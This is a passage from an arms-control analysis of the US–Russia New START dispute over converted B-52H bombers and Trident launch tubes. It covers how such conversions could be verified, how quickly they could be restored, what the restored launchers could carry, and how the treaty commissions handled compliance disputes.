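The switch presumably lets the crew send a code the weapon needs to work, and the plate presumably blocks the place where a new switch would go. In Vaddi and Acton's shorter account, the United States cut the nuclear arming circuits and removed the pre-arming switches. A cap covers the end of a wire that stays in the aircraft, so much of the nuclear wiring probably remained after the conversion. The attachment points also stayed, because the United States was unwilling to remove equipment that its conventional munitions also used.

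A satellite can't see any of these changes, so the air force planned to add a visible sign. Before the work began, Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said it would be "a box" visible from outside, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By 2026, observers were using a sign on the nuclear aircraft instead. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage. The air force may have changed its plan, or the converted and nuclear aircraft may each have their own sign.

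Neither Wilson nor TWZ explained whether a B-52H needs the antennas for its nuclear mission. If it doesn't, the antennas only show which role the bomber has, like the differences SALT II accepted for existing cruise missile carriers.

### Why 41 conversions left 30 conventional bombers

*New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen, 2018) dates the first B-52H conversion to September 2015 and the last of the 41 to early 2017. In 2026, TWZ counted only 30 conventional-only aircraft in a fleet of 76. Both figures can be right. Kristensen reports that another 46 B-52Hs kept their nuclear role, for a total of 87. TWZ's figures also leave 46 nuclear bombers, so the 11 missing aircraft must all be converted bombers outside the fleet, most likely in storage at Davis-Monthan.

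A nuclear bomber in storage counted under the treaty until the air force converted or eliminated it, because the rules were based on nuclear equipment, whether or not the aircraft could fly. Converting it presumably let the air force keep it as a possible replacement for a lost or damaged aircraft. The air force's early plans were also closer to 30 conversions than to 41. Wilson spoke of 30, and Maj. Gen. William Chambers, who was responsible for nuclear integration at air force headquarters, had earlier spoken of about 34, which suggests that both men were thinking of aircraft in service.

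Russia wants all 41 bombers counted again. The 11 in storage are much less of a threat than the other 30, because someone would have to make a stored bomber airworthy before its nuclear wiring mattered.

### Bombers that counted without a nuclear mission

The conversions hardly affected the number of bombers that the United States planned to use in a nuclear war. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen worked out the size of the bomber force from the first treaty totals, published in 2011. The United States had declared 882 deployed missiles and bombers. He subtracted 450 ICBMs and 288 SLBMs, which left 144 bombers, and estimated that only about 60 of these had nuclear missions. The rest were B-52Hs and B-1Bs that counted because they still had some nuclear equipment, and he called them "phantom" bombers. Since each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, about 84 of the 1,800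 deployed warheads in the American total were counted for aircraft with no nuclear mission.

The air force began its reductions with B-52Gs, an older model it no longer operated, and then turned to surplus B-52Hs. By September 2017 it had 66 nuclear bombers, 49 of them deployed. The number deployed had fallen by almost two-thirds since 2011, but Kristensen judged that the number of bombers with nuclear strike missions was about the same.

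Converting phantom bombers was more than bookkeeping, because they were also a reserve. The air force could have given one a nuclear mission without modifying the aircraft, using only a trained crew and a share of the weapons. After a conversion, technicians would also have had to put the nuclear equipment back. This extra step was a modest gain for Russia, provided that the equipment had really been removed.

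The phantoms also show why the treaty counted equipment rather than missions. A bomber's mission is set in war plans, which the other side can't inspect and the owner can change quickly. The United States could not have excluded these aircraft just by stating that it had no nuclear use for them.

### Russia's objection and its proposal

Russia says it cannot confirm that the converted B-52Hs are incapable of launching long-range nuclear cruise missiles. It considers the alterations too slight and too easy to reverse. Its inspectors also saw them on only one aircraft at the exhibition.

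Inspections could have reduced the doubt about the other 40. The Third Agreed Statement, the side agreement that let nuclear and converted bombers of the same type share a base, also gave Russia a right to recheck the converted ones. On each Type One inspection of such a base, its inspectors could choose up to two converted aircraft and check that they were still incapable of nuclear use. Seeing all 30 bombers in service would have taken at least 15 inspections. If a base had 15 converted bombers and technicians had secretly restored three, a random choice of two would have included at least one restored aircraft about 37 per cent of the time (1 − 66/105).

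Inspectors also had to be able to recognise a restored aircraft. They could look for the inhibitor plate and capped wires shown at the exhibition, but a switch could be installed elsewhere in the cockpit and a cable run along another route. Finding a nuclear connector would prove that something was wrong, but inspectors couldn't rule one out just by checking the expected place. A bomber has so much wiring that they can't realistically search everywhere, and the owner wouldn't let them.

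The United States offered a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to return the B-52Hs to their earlier configuration. The declaration addressed intentions, which a later government could change, but Russia had asked about capability. Russia wanted further measures, though it was open to additional inspections, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles*.

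Russia also proposed that the United States keep converted bombers at air bases with no nuclear infrastructure. The United States refused, and had a good legal case because Russia had agreed to shared bases in the treaty. It also had practical reasons. Chambers had told reporters that "we see benefit" in keeping conventional-only aircraft in both B-52 wings, presumably because they could share mechanics, spare parts and crews with the nuclear bombers.

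Vaddi and Acton conclude that the proposal went beyond the treaty's requirements. They also read it as a tacit admission by Moscow that its concerns had no technical solution. That is probably right, since Moscow would have asked for another cable to be severed if it thought that would resolve its concerns. The proposal may also have been a bargaining position, because rearranging air force bases would be expensive and Moscow could easily drop the demand in exchange for something else.

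While the air force was still preparing the conversion, Chambers also said that the method "has to be approved by both parties to the treaty", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This is awkward for the American side. As with the launch tubes, the better reading of the treaty is that a conversion did not need the other side's consent. A general's comment to reporters doesn't change that, and he may have been speaking loosely about the exhibition. Still, it suggests that at least one senior American officer also expected Russia to have a say.

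### Why Russia accepted the B-1B

The US Air Force converted its entire fleet of B-1B heavy bombers. Workers welded a sleeve into the attachment points for external pylons so that cruise missile pylons no longer fitted, and removed the weapons-bay connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons. The air force could give up the external attachment points because the B-1B carries its conventional weapons mainly inside the fuselage. The conversion could therefore use a solid obstacle that inspectors could see, whereas a similar obstacle on the B-52H would have stopped it from carrying its conventional missiles.

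The First Agreed Statement set out how Russia would check these aircraft. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, the United States had to exhibit a converted B-1B and identify the features that distinguished it from a nuclear one. Any already converted B-1B with the same features then also moved into the non-nuclear category. Once the last B-1B was converted, the type left the treaty's database, and its two bases, Ellsworth in South Dakota and Dyess in Texas, became "formerly declared facilities". Each year, Russia could inspect up to three aircraft of its choice at one of the two bases. Its inspectors had no right to examine a converted B-1B that was visiting another base.

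On paper, this gave Russia less access than it had to the B-52Hs. It could examine at most three B-1Bs a year, but two converted B-52Hs on every Type One visit to a shared base. Russia still accepted the B-1B conversions while disputing the B-52H ones. Vaddi and Acton attribute this acceptance partly to the B-1Bs being based separately from bombers that counted as nuclear.

Converting the whole type probably helped too. If no B-1B has a nuclear role, any B-1B parked beside a nuclear weapon would be clear evidence of a violation. A B-52H parked there might be one of the 46 allowed a nuclear role, and an observer would have to check its identifier or antennas to tell. Nuclear training by B-52H crews wouldn't be clear evidence either, because some of them are supposed to do it.

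The B-1B and B-52H cases differ in too many ways to tell how much separate basing contributed by itself. The B-1B also had blocked attachments and a uniform fleet, and Russia accepted it during the negotiations of 2009 and 2010, when relations were much better. Moving the converted B-52Hs to their own base might have eased Russian doubts, but the B-1B case doesn't show that it would have ended them.

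### Evidence from outside the aircraft

Separate basing was persuasive because a nuclear bomber depends on much more than its wiring. People have to store and guard the weapons, bring them to the aircraft and load them, and crews have to practise. If the owner has none of these arrangements for its converted bombers, that is circumstantial evidence that it doesn't use them for nuclear missions, even when they look much the same as nuclear bombers.

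| What the other side observes | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The home base has no nuclear storage or loading equipment | Crews can't arm the bombers there | The bombers can fly to a base that has both |
| No nuclear weapons arrive at the base | The owner isn't preparing the bombers for nuclear use | Weapons can travel in closed vehicles or aircraft |
| The crews don't train for nuclear missions | They would need time to become ready | Crews from nuclear bombers of the same type could replace them |
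| The bombers take no part in nuclear exercises | War plans probably don't include them | The owner can change its plans without an exercise |

New START produced some information of this kind. Each side had to notify the other when a heavy bomber of a type subject to the treaty stayed at certain places for more than 24 hours. Each year, it also had to give 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers, if it held any, but it could hold any number of others.

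For stored bombers, the treaty relied more openly on indirect evidence. At Davis-Monthan, workers seal aircraft against dust, damp and heat, sometimes covering doors and access panels. The United States had to show Russia these sealed bombers within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors could choose one of each type and look into its weapons bays. For the rest, they examined the sealing from outside and read the identifiers. They could infer that the other bays were empty, because an air force doesn't keep nuclear weapons in an aircraft it has sealed for desert storage. But the inspectors were checking only that no weapons were on board, which is easier to infer from an aircraft's surroundings than whether it could ever carry them.

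### Rules for existing and new bombers

Vaddi and Acton would use circumstantial evidence more systematically in a treaty to follow New START, but mainly for aircraft that neither side had yet deployed. Both countries were developing a new heavy bomber, the American B-21 and the Russian PAK-DA, and both might want to exempt some of them as purely conventional. The proposed rules treat these aircraft quite differently from older ones:

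- **Existing bombers.** Russia would accept the 41 B-52H conversions, and the United States could convert more B-52Hs in the same way. Russia could convert bombers of any one type that it had deployed before New START took effect. Converted bombers would not count, and could share bases with nuclear ones. The B-1B would keep its existing arrangements.
- **New bombers.** Before a type's first deployment, the owner would designate its aircraft as nuclear or non-nuclear. Non-nuclear aircraft would be exempt only if they were based where there was no infrastructure for storing or handling nuclear weapons. The owner could later make a non-nuclear bomber nuclear by moving it to a nuclear base, where it would start to count. It could never move one in the other direction.

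Under both sets of rules, each non-nuclear bomber except the B-1B would have a unique identifier, and its owner would report when it left national territory or joined a major exercise.

The ban on moving new bombers from nuclear to non-nuclear status would eliminate conversion claims for these aircraft, so inspectors would never have to decide whether workers had removed enough equipment. A bomber always based at a non-nuclear base could in principle contain hidden nuclear wiring, but it would never have had a declared nuclear role, and its base would lack the means to support one. The owner would lose flexibility, since a bomber designated as nuclear would count as nuclear for as long as it existed.

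The concession on the B-52H is harder to defend as consistent, because Vaddi and Acton ask for separate bases for the B-21 but not for the B-52H, which started the argument. They consider the B-52H issue less serious than the dispute over launch tubes, and Kristensen's figures support them. Each B-2A can carry up to 16 nuclear bombs and each B-52H up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 20 B-2As and 46 nuclear B-52Hs could carry 1,240 weapons in total. He estimated that the United States had nearly 1,000 weapons for its bombers. About a quarter of those bombers were not deployed at the time, so the usable capacity was roughly the size of the stockpile. Restoring the converted B-52Hs would have spread the weapons over more aircraft and made them harder to destroy on the ground, but the air force would have had few extra weapons to put on them.

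Russia's interest in converted bombers is also partly about conventional weapons. Vaddi and Acton note that Russia fears conventional attacks on its nuclear forces, and a converted B-52H can still carry many accurate missiles over long distances. They would therefore ban bombers that don't count toward treaty limits from carrying air-launched ballistic missiles and boost-glide missiles (which glide at very high speed after a rocket launch) with ranges above 600 kilometres. The reports on exercises would also address Russia's fear by helping to show that neither country was rehearsing such an attack.

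Whether circumstantial evidence is enough depends on what the other side wants to rule out. Preparing 30 bombers at a non-nuclear base for nuclear missions would take weapons, vehicles, guards and months of training, and satellites and other intelligence would very likely detect some of it. For a plan on that scale, separate basing is probably better evidence than an inspection of two aircraft's wiring, because it covers the whole group all the time. It is much weaker evidence against a small or sudden effort. A handful of bombers with working arming circuits could fly to a nuclear base in a few hours and load there, and if they were B-52Hs, trained crews would already be there.

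Evidence about basing and training also cannot show that a bomber meets New START's standard. An aircraft with every nuclear switch in place is capable of employing nuclear weapons even if it is always kept at a base without them, as the phantom bombers were. A future treaty could accept basing and training as part of the proof, but it would have to define a non-nuclear bomber partly by how its owner keeps and uses it. The owner would then have to keep providing the evidence for as long as it wanted the exemption, whereas a bomber cut in two only has to stay visible to satellites for 60 days.

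## How long it takes to undo a conversion

An owner with enough time and money can undo almost any conversion that leaves a machine in service. Asking whether a conversion is reversible is therefore less useful than asking how long the owner would need to restore the capability, how much the work would cost, and how long the other side would take to notice.

### Warning time

Restoration time runs from the start of the work until the launcher or bomber can do its nuclear job again. Detection delay runs from the same moment until the other side concludes that a reconversion is under way. Warning time is the difference between them:

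warning time = restoration time − detection delay

If undoing a conversion takes less time than detecting the work, the other side finds out only after the owner has finished. Earlier detection helps only if it leaves the other side enough time to respond, for instance by loading more warheads onto its own missiles.

Public evidence on restoration times is thin. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as New START expired in February 2026, estimates that reopening the converted Trident tubes would probably take "several months, if not years". It doesn't specify whether that estimate covers one submarine or all 14. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* describes the amount of effort required as unclear. The examples below therefore use assumed figures.

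Launch tubes are the more favourable case for Russia. Suppose that the navy needs three months per boat and works on two boats at a time, and that Russia recognises the restoration after six months because satellites have shown several boats spending longer in port than usual. Restoring all 14 boats would take 7 × 3 = 21 months, so Russia would have 15 months' warning before the last boats were finished. But by the time Russia noticed, the navy would already have restored 16 tubes on four boats.

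Russia could get no warning before converted bombers were restored. Suppose that technicians need two weeks to restore a B-52H and work on five at a time. They would restore the 30 converted bombers in service in six batches, over 12 weeks. If Russia took 20 weeks to notice, because the work happened in hangars and the aircraft looked the same afterwards, it would find out eight weeks after the last bomber was finished.

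This result depends heavily on the pace of the work. The air force completed its 41 conversions in about 16 months, or roughly 2.5 a month. At that rate, it would need a year to restore 30, and the same 20-week delay would leave Russia with about seven months' warning. But the air force finished those conversions a year before the treaty's deadline, so it probably wasn't rushing, and an owner planning a breakout would work faster if it could.

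Both examples assume that the owner works in secret, but the United States has so far acted openly with its launch tubes. According to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), an unofficial copy of a law enacted on 4 July 2025, Congress provided $62 million "to convert Ohio-class submarine tubes to accept additional missiles". It barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after New START was due to expire. Russian planners could read about the work almost eight months before the navy could use the money to sign a contract. The detection delay was negative, so the warning time was longer than the restoration time. Russia could not count on such notice of a programme that the United States wanted to hide.

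### The price of a restored tube or bomber

If the $62 million covers all 56 tubes, the work will cost about $1.1 million per tube, or $4.4 million per submarine. The law doesn't specify how many tubes the money is for, so the cost per tube could be higher.

That is much cheaper than buying new tubes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026) gives the navy's estimate for buying 12 Columbia-class submarines, the replacements for the Ohio class, as $146 billion. Each will have 16 tubes, according to Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, an article by a serving officer in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. That comes to about $760 million per tube. This comparison overstates the saving, because the price of a new tube includes part of the cost of a submarine that the navy needs anyway. But it explains why anyone who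 wants more launchers at sea soon would look first at the converted tubes.

Restoring the tubes would have drawbacks besides the expense. The Federation of American Scientists expects significant opposition within the government to the work. Each boat would also lose time at sea. The Arms Control Association expects about one Ohio-class boat a year to reach its planned retirement between 2027 and 2040, so the navy would use some restored tubes for only a few years.

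TWZ cites two views from 2024 that differ on even the rough cost of reconverting the B-52H. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought the air force could do the work without much difficulty because the necessary wiring was probably still in place. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said it would cost a great deal of money. They may agree about the engineering, since reinstalling a switch could be simple even if certifying and maintaining 30 more nuclear bombers into the 2050s would be expensive.

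### What the restored launchers could carry

A Trident missile can carry up to eight warheads but normally carries an average of four or five, according to the Arms Control Association. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of the annual estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, supports this average. It lists about 1,370 warheads on American ballistic missiles. Subtracting 400 for the Minuteman missiles, which carry one each, leaves about 970 for about 220 deployed Tridents, or about 4.4 each.

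Restoring 56 tubes would add 224 to 280 warheads at four or five per missile, or 448 at eight. TWZ gives a maximum of 14 per missile for some types of warhead, which would add 784, but the same article gives the wrong number of submarines, and both the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists use eight.

The navy would need 56 more missiles to fill the converted tubes. On the 2019 figures, it had enough Tridents to fill these and every accountable tube, with 112 left for tests and maintenance. It has used some missiles in tests since then and can't easily replace them. In *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, his testimony to Congress, Wolfe (2026), the admiral in charge of the Trident programme, wrote that producing more of the current missiles "is not practical" because parts are obsolete and too few suppliers remain.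 The navy does not plan to field the next version until 2039. So each missile placed in a restored tube would come from a reserve that has to last for more than a decade.

The navy also doesn't keep all 14 boats loaded. Its 220 deployed missiles would fill 11 boats at 20 each. If it restored the tubes but kept the same number of boats loaded, it would fill 44 of the 56 restored tubes and add 176 to 220 warheads, at the usual four or five per missile.

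If the navy loads its missiles fully, the supply of warheads limits what the restored tubes can add. The Arms Control Association counts about 1,500 W76-1 warheads, 25 W76-2s and 384 W88s for the Trident, 1,909 in all. Putting eight on each of the 220 missiles already deployed would use 1,760, leaving about 150 for the restored tubes, one-third of the 448 they could carry. The tubes would mainly let the navy spread the same warheads over more missiles.

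The bombers are even shorter of weapons. At 20 cruise missiles each, the 41 converted B-52Hs could carry 820, and the 30 of them in service could carry 600. But the air force has only about 500 nuclear cruise missiles for the B-52H, fewer than the 920 that its other 46 B-52Hs can already carry. The air force plans to buy more than 1,000 replacement missiles, which could ease the shortage, although the B-52H will share them with the new B-21.

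### Adding warheads to deployed missiles

The United States has a larger reserve in the missiles it already deploys, most of which carry fewer warheads than they could. Adding warheads to them, called uploading, requires no reconversion. It would have put the country over New START's warhead limit without changing the number of launchers.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the submarine missiles could in theory carry 800 to 900 more warheads. It thinks 400 to 500 is more realistic, because war planners want some lightly loaded missiles for smaller attacks. The ICBM force could perhaps double from 400 warheads to 800. About half of the Minuteman missiles use a re-entry vehicle that would let them carry three warheads each, and the air force could put missiles in 50 empty silos. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reported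 that the air force fired a Minuteman with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle in March 2026. The air force had sometimes done the same while the treaty was in force.

The table compares these options with the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The totals cannot be added together, because several options would draw on the same stocks.

| Option | Warheads added on paper | Share of 1,550 | Main constraint |
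|---|---|---|---|
| 56 restored tubes, four or five warheads per missile | 224–280 | 14–18% | Spare missiles and months of work |
| 56 restored tubes, eight warheads per missile | 448 | 29% | Warhead stock, if other Tridents are also full |
| 41 restored B-52Hs, 20 cruise missiles each | 820 | 53% | About 500 missiles, which other B-52Hs can already carry |
| Deployed Tridents uploaded to the maximum | 800–900 | 52–58% | Loss of flexibility; 400–500 is more realistic |
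| Minutemans uploaded and empty silos filled | Up to 400 | 26% | Money, staff and several years for the silos |

The third row shows what the bombers could carry, since New START counted each one as a single warhead.

Putting one more warhead on each deployed Trident missile would add 220 warheads, about as many as filling all 56 restored tubes with missiles carrying four warheads each. Loading the extra warheads would still take the navy many months, because each submarine would have to come into port in turn, but the navy would not have to find extra missiles or rebuild any launch equipment. The air force could make the fastest increase by putting weapons on bombers that are already nuclear-capable, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks would take days or weeks.

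Reversing conversions was therefore a minor route to breakout for the United States. It is also a minor part of American fears about Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators in February 2026 that Russia might begin "a rapid upload campaign", adding warheads to its existing missiles, once the treaty ended. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarine-launched missiles.

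The tubes still have some military value. A navy can put more warheads at sea by loading its existing missiles more heavily, but that makes small attacks harder to plan. Restoring tubes lets it instead carry more missiles on each boat, with fewer warheads on each missile. Adm. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2026 that additional launchers at sea would be "very beneficial" (Liang 2026, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*).

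### What the United States has done since February 2026

In the fiscal 2025 defence act, which became law in December 2024, Congress authorised the air force to make the conventional B-52Hs nuclear-capable again once New START had expired. According to TWZ, the act did not require this and gave no time or cost for the work. The $62 million for launch tubes followed seven months later. Heather Williams, a nuclear policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, linked that money to the treaty's expiry in a commentary for War on the Rocks.

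After the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command announced that it could restore the whole B-52 fleet, but did not say that it would. The command declined to comment on its force posture, and TWZ noted that the government had not announced a plan to use the capability.

Press reports conflict on whether the navy has begun adding missiles to its submarines. Citing the New York Times, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the navy had begun putting "more ICBMs onto some submarines". ICBMs are land-based missiles, so the wording is at least careless. TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* (2026), a fuller account of the Times report published the same day, describes reactivating the tubes as only "one potential step".

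The second version is more likely to be right. Semafor's report appeared five days after the treaty expired and almost three weeks before the navy could commit the $62 million, and reconversion probably takes months. The navy could have put more missiles into ordinary tubes that were empty, which would fit Semafor's wording without any reconversion, but no official statement confirms even that.

Later evidence supports this. In May, the Arms Control Association still listed 20 missiles per submarine and described only some B-52Hs as nuclear-capable. Liang's account of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request mentions no money for restoring tubes or bombers, but that proves little about the tubes, since the $62 million remains available until September 2029. Howard's article in the October issue of *Proceedings* gives 20 operational tubes per boat. Howard is a naval officer but was not speaking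 for the navy, and a journal article can miss recent shipyard work.

As of October 2026, Congress has funded restoring launch tubes and authorised restoring bombers, and the air force has said it is ready. No public official source shows that the navy or the air force has restored any tubes or aircraft.

### What this means for the dispute

Restoring the tubes and bombers now would not break any rule. It also would not undermine the American legal argument, because the United States never claimed its conversions were irreversible.

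But the evidence settles part of the factual dispute in Russia's favour. Congress has set aside a modest sum to return the tubes to use, and the command that flies the B-52Hs says it can reverse their conversion. The United States had once offered to disavow this step in a cabinet-level declaration, but Congress authorised it within about six years of Russia's 2018 letter.

The evidence on speed helps Russia's case less. If the Federation of American Scientists is right that the converted tubes need months or years of work, they differ from the ordinary empty tubes that New START counted, which needed only a missile. The United States would then have some practical as well as legal justification for not counting them. The bombers are harder to judge because no restoration time has been published. The lack of visible work since February does not prove that the conversions are hard to undo,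 because the president may not have ordered any.

A future treaty could define a converted launcher partly by how long it would take to restore, for example by requiring that the owner need at least a year to restore an agreed number. Restoration time would measure the risk better than the word "incapable" does, but the owner would know far more than the other side about how fast its shipyards and hangars could work. Inspectors would have to judge the owner's claimed restoration time from visible physical changes, such as a liner welded to the wall of a launch tube, and from how many boats or aircraft the owner could work on at once.

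## How disputes over conversion claims are handled

Since 1972, Washington and Moscow have taken disputes over arms treaties to consultative commissions, where their officials meet in private and can decide only what both governments accept. These commissions have settled many technical disputes, including one over covers on Trident missiles, which resembled the later dispute over Trident launch tubes. But they never settled the dispute over the American conversions, and no court could rule on whether the United States had 800 launchers and bombers or 901.

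### Commissions without a judge

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission on 21 December 1972. Its founding *Memorandum of Understanding* made it responsible for the treaty limiting missile defences, the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons and an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Its regulations were approved the following May (Standing Consultative Commission, 1973). A commissioner headed each side's delegation, and the two took turns presiding. Either commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's remit, even without notice. According to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, an American description, it met in Geneva at least twice a year, and privacy made the exchanges franker. Melvin Laird, the US defense secretary, wanted it staffed quickly and argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President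 Nixon* that it could identify compliance problems early, so that later agreements could avoid them.

START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had more detailed rules. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, signed in 1991, either side could call a session, and the other had 14 days to reply. Delegations could include technical experts, and the commission could form working groups. A side with an urgent concern about compliance could call a special session. The other side had seven days to reply and could delay the start by no more than ten days, and the session had to finish within 30 days. The side with the concern could also propose a "visit with special right of access" to the place where it suspected a violation, but the visit went ahead only if the other side agreed.

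When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia and the United States as parties to START I. The commission's agreements took effect only when all five had consented, although in most cases, if a party had not signed an agreement, failing to respond within 30 days counted as consent.

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) followed the same model. According to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the commission could resolve compliance questions, agree on additional measures and decide whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. It could also change the Protocol, as long as the change didn't affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. A change that did would have been an amendment, which needed the US Senate's approval.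 A rule that every converted tube had to be too narrow for a missile would probably have required an amendment, because it would have taken away options the Protocol gave the owner. The commission could probably have added an inspection procedure without one.

The fact sheet says the BCC could "resolve" questions, but this only meant the two governments could agree on an answer. If they didn't, the commission could not impose one.

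The BCC's discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were normally public, so outsiders can read about the disputes it settled but learn little about the rest. Most of its published work is routine. *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013), for example, records a decision on the number of missile launches for which the two sides would exchange flight data that year. None of the eight agreements from 2012 to 2017, starting with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), deals with converting a launcher or a bomber. Four cover flight data, and the others cover seals, radiation detectors, Trident inspections and reporting dates.

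### What the sides can disagree about

Disputes over conversions can be about four different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Subject of the dispute | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Did the navy remove the gas generator from this tube? | A look inside |
| The meaning of a term | Does "incapable" mean permanently incapable? | An agreed interpretation |
| Whether the evidence is sufficient | Does a steel closure show that the tube can't launch a missile? | A demonstration or a further measurement |
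| Good faith | Does the owner plan to restore the tube? Does the other side want a solution or a grievance? | Behaviour over several years |

Governments can easily apply the wrong remedy. Russia's complaint about the B-52Hs was about evidence, but the United States offered a declaration that addressed good faith. In the dispute over launch tubes, the United States defended its reading of "incapable", which did not show Russian inspectors what the navy had removed.

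### The Trident II warhead cover

START I counted each Trident II as carrying eight warheads, and Russian inspectors had the right to check that no missile carried more. The United States put a hard cover over the missile's front section during these inspections. Russia was concerned that its inspectors could not confirm the number of warheads with the cover in place.

The United States held a demonstration at its submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, on 7–9 February 2005. That November, the two sides agreed on an extra procedure, which the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) sets out:

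1. Each inspector viewed the covered front section for up to 15 minutes.
2. The team leader chose two groups of two inspectors, who examined the measuring device in turn.
3. While each group watched, American personnel measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor.
4. Each measurement had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark from the demonstration, which was 23 centimetres for one version of the missile and 24 for the other.
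5. The two measurements were averaged, and the results went into the inspection report.

If the average was within three centimetres of the benchmark, the inspectors accepted that the cover sat as it had at the demonstration. They then accepted that the missile had no more than eight warheads, presumably because the demonstration had convinced Russia that a cover in that position couldn't hide a ninth. In the report's column for what they had confirmed, the inspectors put an asterisk instead of a number, with a note that they had "indirectly confirmed" the limit of eight.

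This wording let the inspectors accept the result without claiming to have counted warheads they had not seen. The United States kept its cover and promised not to put more than eight warheads on a Trident II while START I was in force.

In February 2014, the Bilateral Consultative Commission adopted a slightly looser version of the 2005 rule for New START. Only the average of the readings had to be within three centimetres of the benchmark. With a benchmark of 23, readings of 19 and 25 would have passed, whereas under the 2005 rule the 19 would have been too low. However, the whole inspection team could now examine the device beforehand to check that it matched the one used in 2005.

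The dispute over launch tubes was similar, because the United States again wanted to cover something that Russia wanted to verify. A comparable settlement would have required the United States to show inspectors what lay beneath the steel closure, and then let them take a measurement they could repeat on other boats. For instance, they might have lowered a probe through a small hole to check that the space for the gas generator was empty. But the United States wasn't willing to let inspectors verify that the components were missing, so the inspectors had nothing to compare such a measurement with.

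### Joint statements and reserved rights

A missile's first stage is shorter without its engine nozzle, so inspectors who identify missiles by measuring them need to know which parts to include. This issue arose with the SS-24, a Soviet solid-fuel ICBM, and by May 1996 the two sides had initialled a joint statement on SS-24 first stages without nozzles attached. Before initialling it, the United States said it would keep the right to measure every part that made up the missile's length, except the front section, when inspecting SS-24s at conversion or elimination sites. It repeated this in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Unclassified Attachment to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XIII* (1996). Recording the reservation separately let the United States accept an arrangement for first stages without giving up its wider right.

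The same document records other actual or possible disputes about bombers. Some B-52Hs had an extra pair of attachment points under the wing. The United States said these supported a package of electronic instruments. Both sides declared that the points were not for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and the United States offered to let inspectors measure the distance between them if questions arose. Russia gave a similar assurance about attachment points on one type of Tu-95 but did not offer a measurement, at least in that document.

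The United States also gave advance notice that it was replacing the covers over the B-1B's pylon attachment points because of a safety defect. The new covers would lack a strip of sealant and have an open drain hole. Without the notice, inspectors who found these changes might have suspected tampering, so the notice probably prevented a dispute.

A disagreement between two governments can remain unresolved for years if neither side's compliance depends on the answer, as happened with one from 1996. Russia maintained that the Minuteman I, an obsolete American missile, was a Minuteman III. The two had first stages of the same size, and the United States had 26 Minuteman I first stages left. It declared their number and location every six months and put decals on them so that inspectors could recognise them. It noted that the disagreement had "no practical consequences", since START I did not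 limit the number of either missile outside a launcher.

### The four training silos

Some disputes over a treaty's wording are easy to settle. New START required a Trident's identifier to be copied "directly on" its launch tube before an inspection of its warheads. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013), the United States and Russia agreed that a sign on a stand or cone beside the hatch was enough. The sign was not literally on the tube, but inspectors could still tell which missile was in which tube.

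The dispute over four American training silos also concerns a definition. New START defined a "silo training launcher" as a "full-scale" silo launcher used for training, and counted such launchers toward the limit of 800. "Full-scale", which has an equivalent in the Russian text, could mean that the silo is the same size as a real one or that it works like one.

The United States also relied on the treaty's definition of an ICBM launcher. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a silo launcher had to meet that definition, which describes a device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch" a missile. The training silos were not meant to launch missiles, so the United States concluded that they were not launchers of any kind. It applied the same reasoning to three engineering models of silos at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, which Russia's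 total of 101 doesn't include.

Russia complains that the United States renamed the silos to exclude them from the count. The *Analysis* acknowledges that START I counted them as training launchers, and nobody claims to have altered them since. But the United States explained the change to the Senate in 2010, before the treaty took effect, and a new treaty may use a new definition. Pavel Podvig, the independent analyst who examined the tube dispute in 2018, largely agreed with the American reading of "full-scale", but he thought the United States should show why it no longer regarded the silos as launchers.

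He also thought this would be easy. One of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo, so Russian officials could presumably have visited without using up an inspection. If they had found a missile or working launch equipment, they would have had a strong complaint. Otherwise, the dispute would have been only about whether a replica launcher counts as a launcher.

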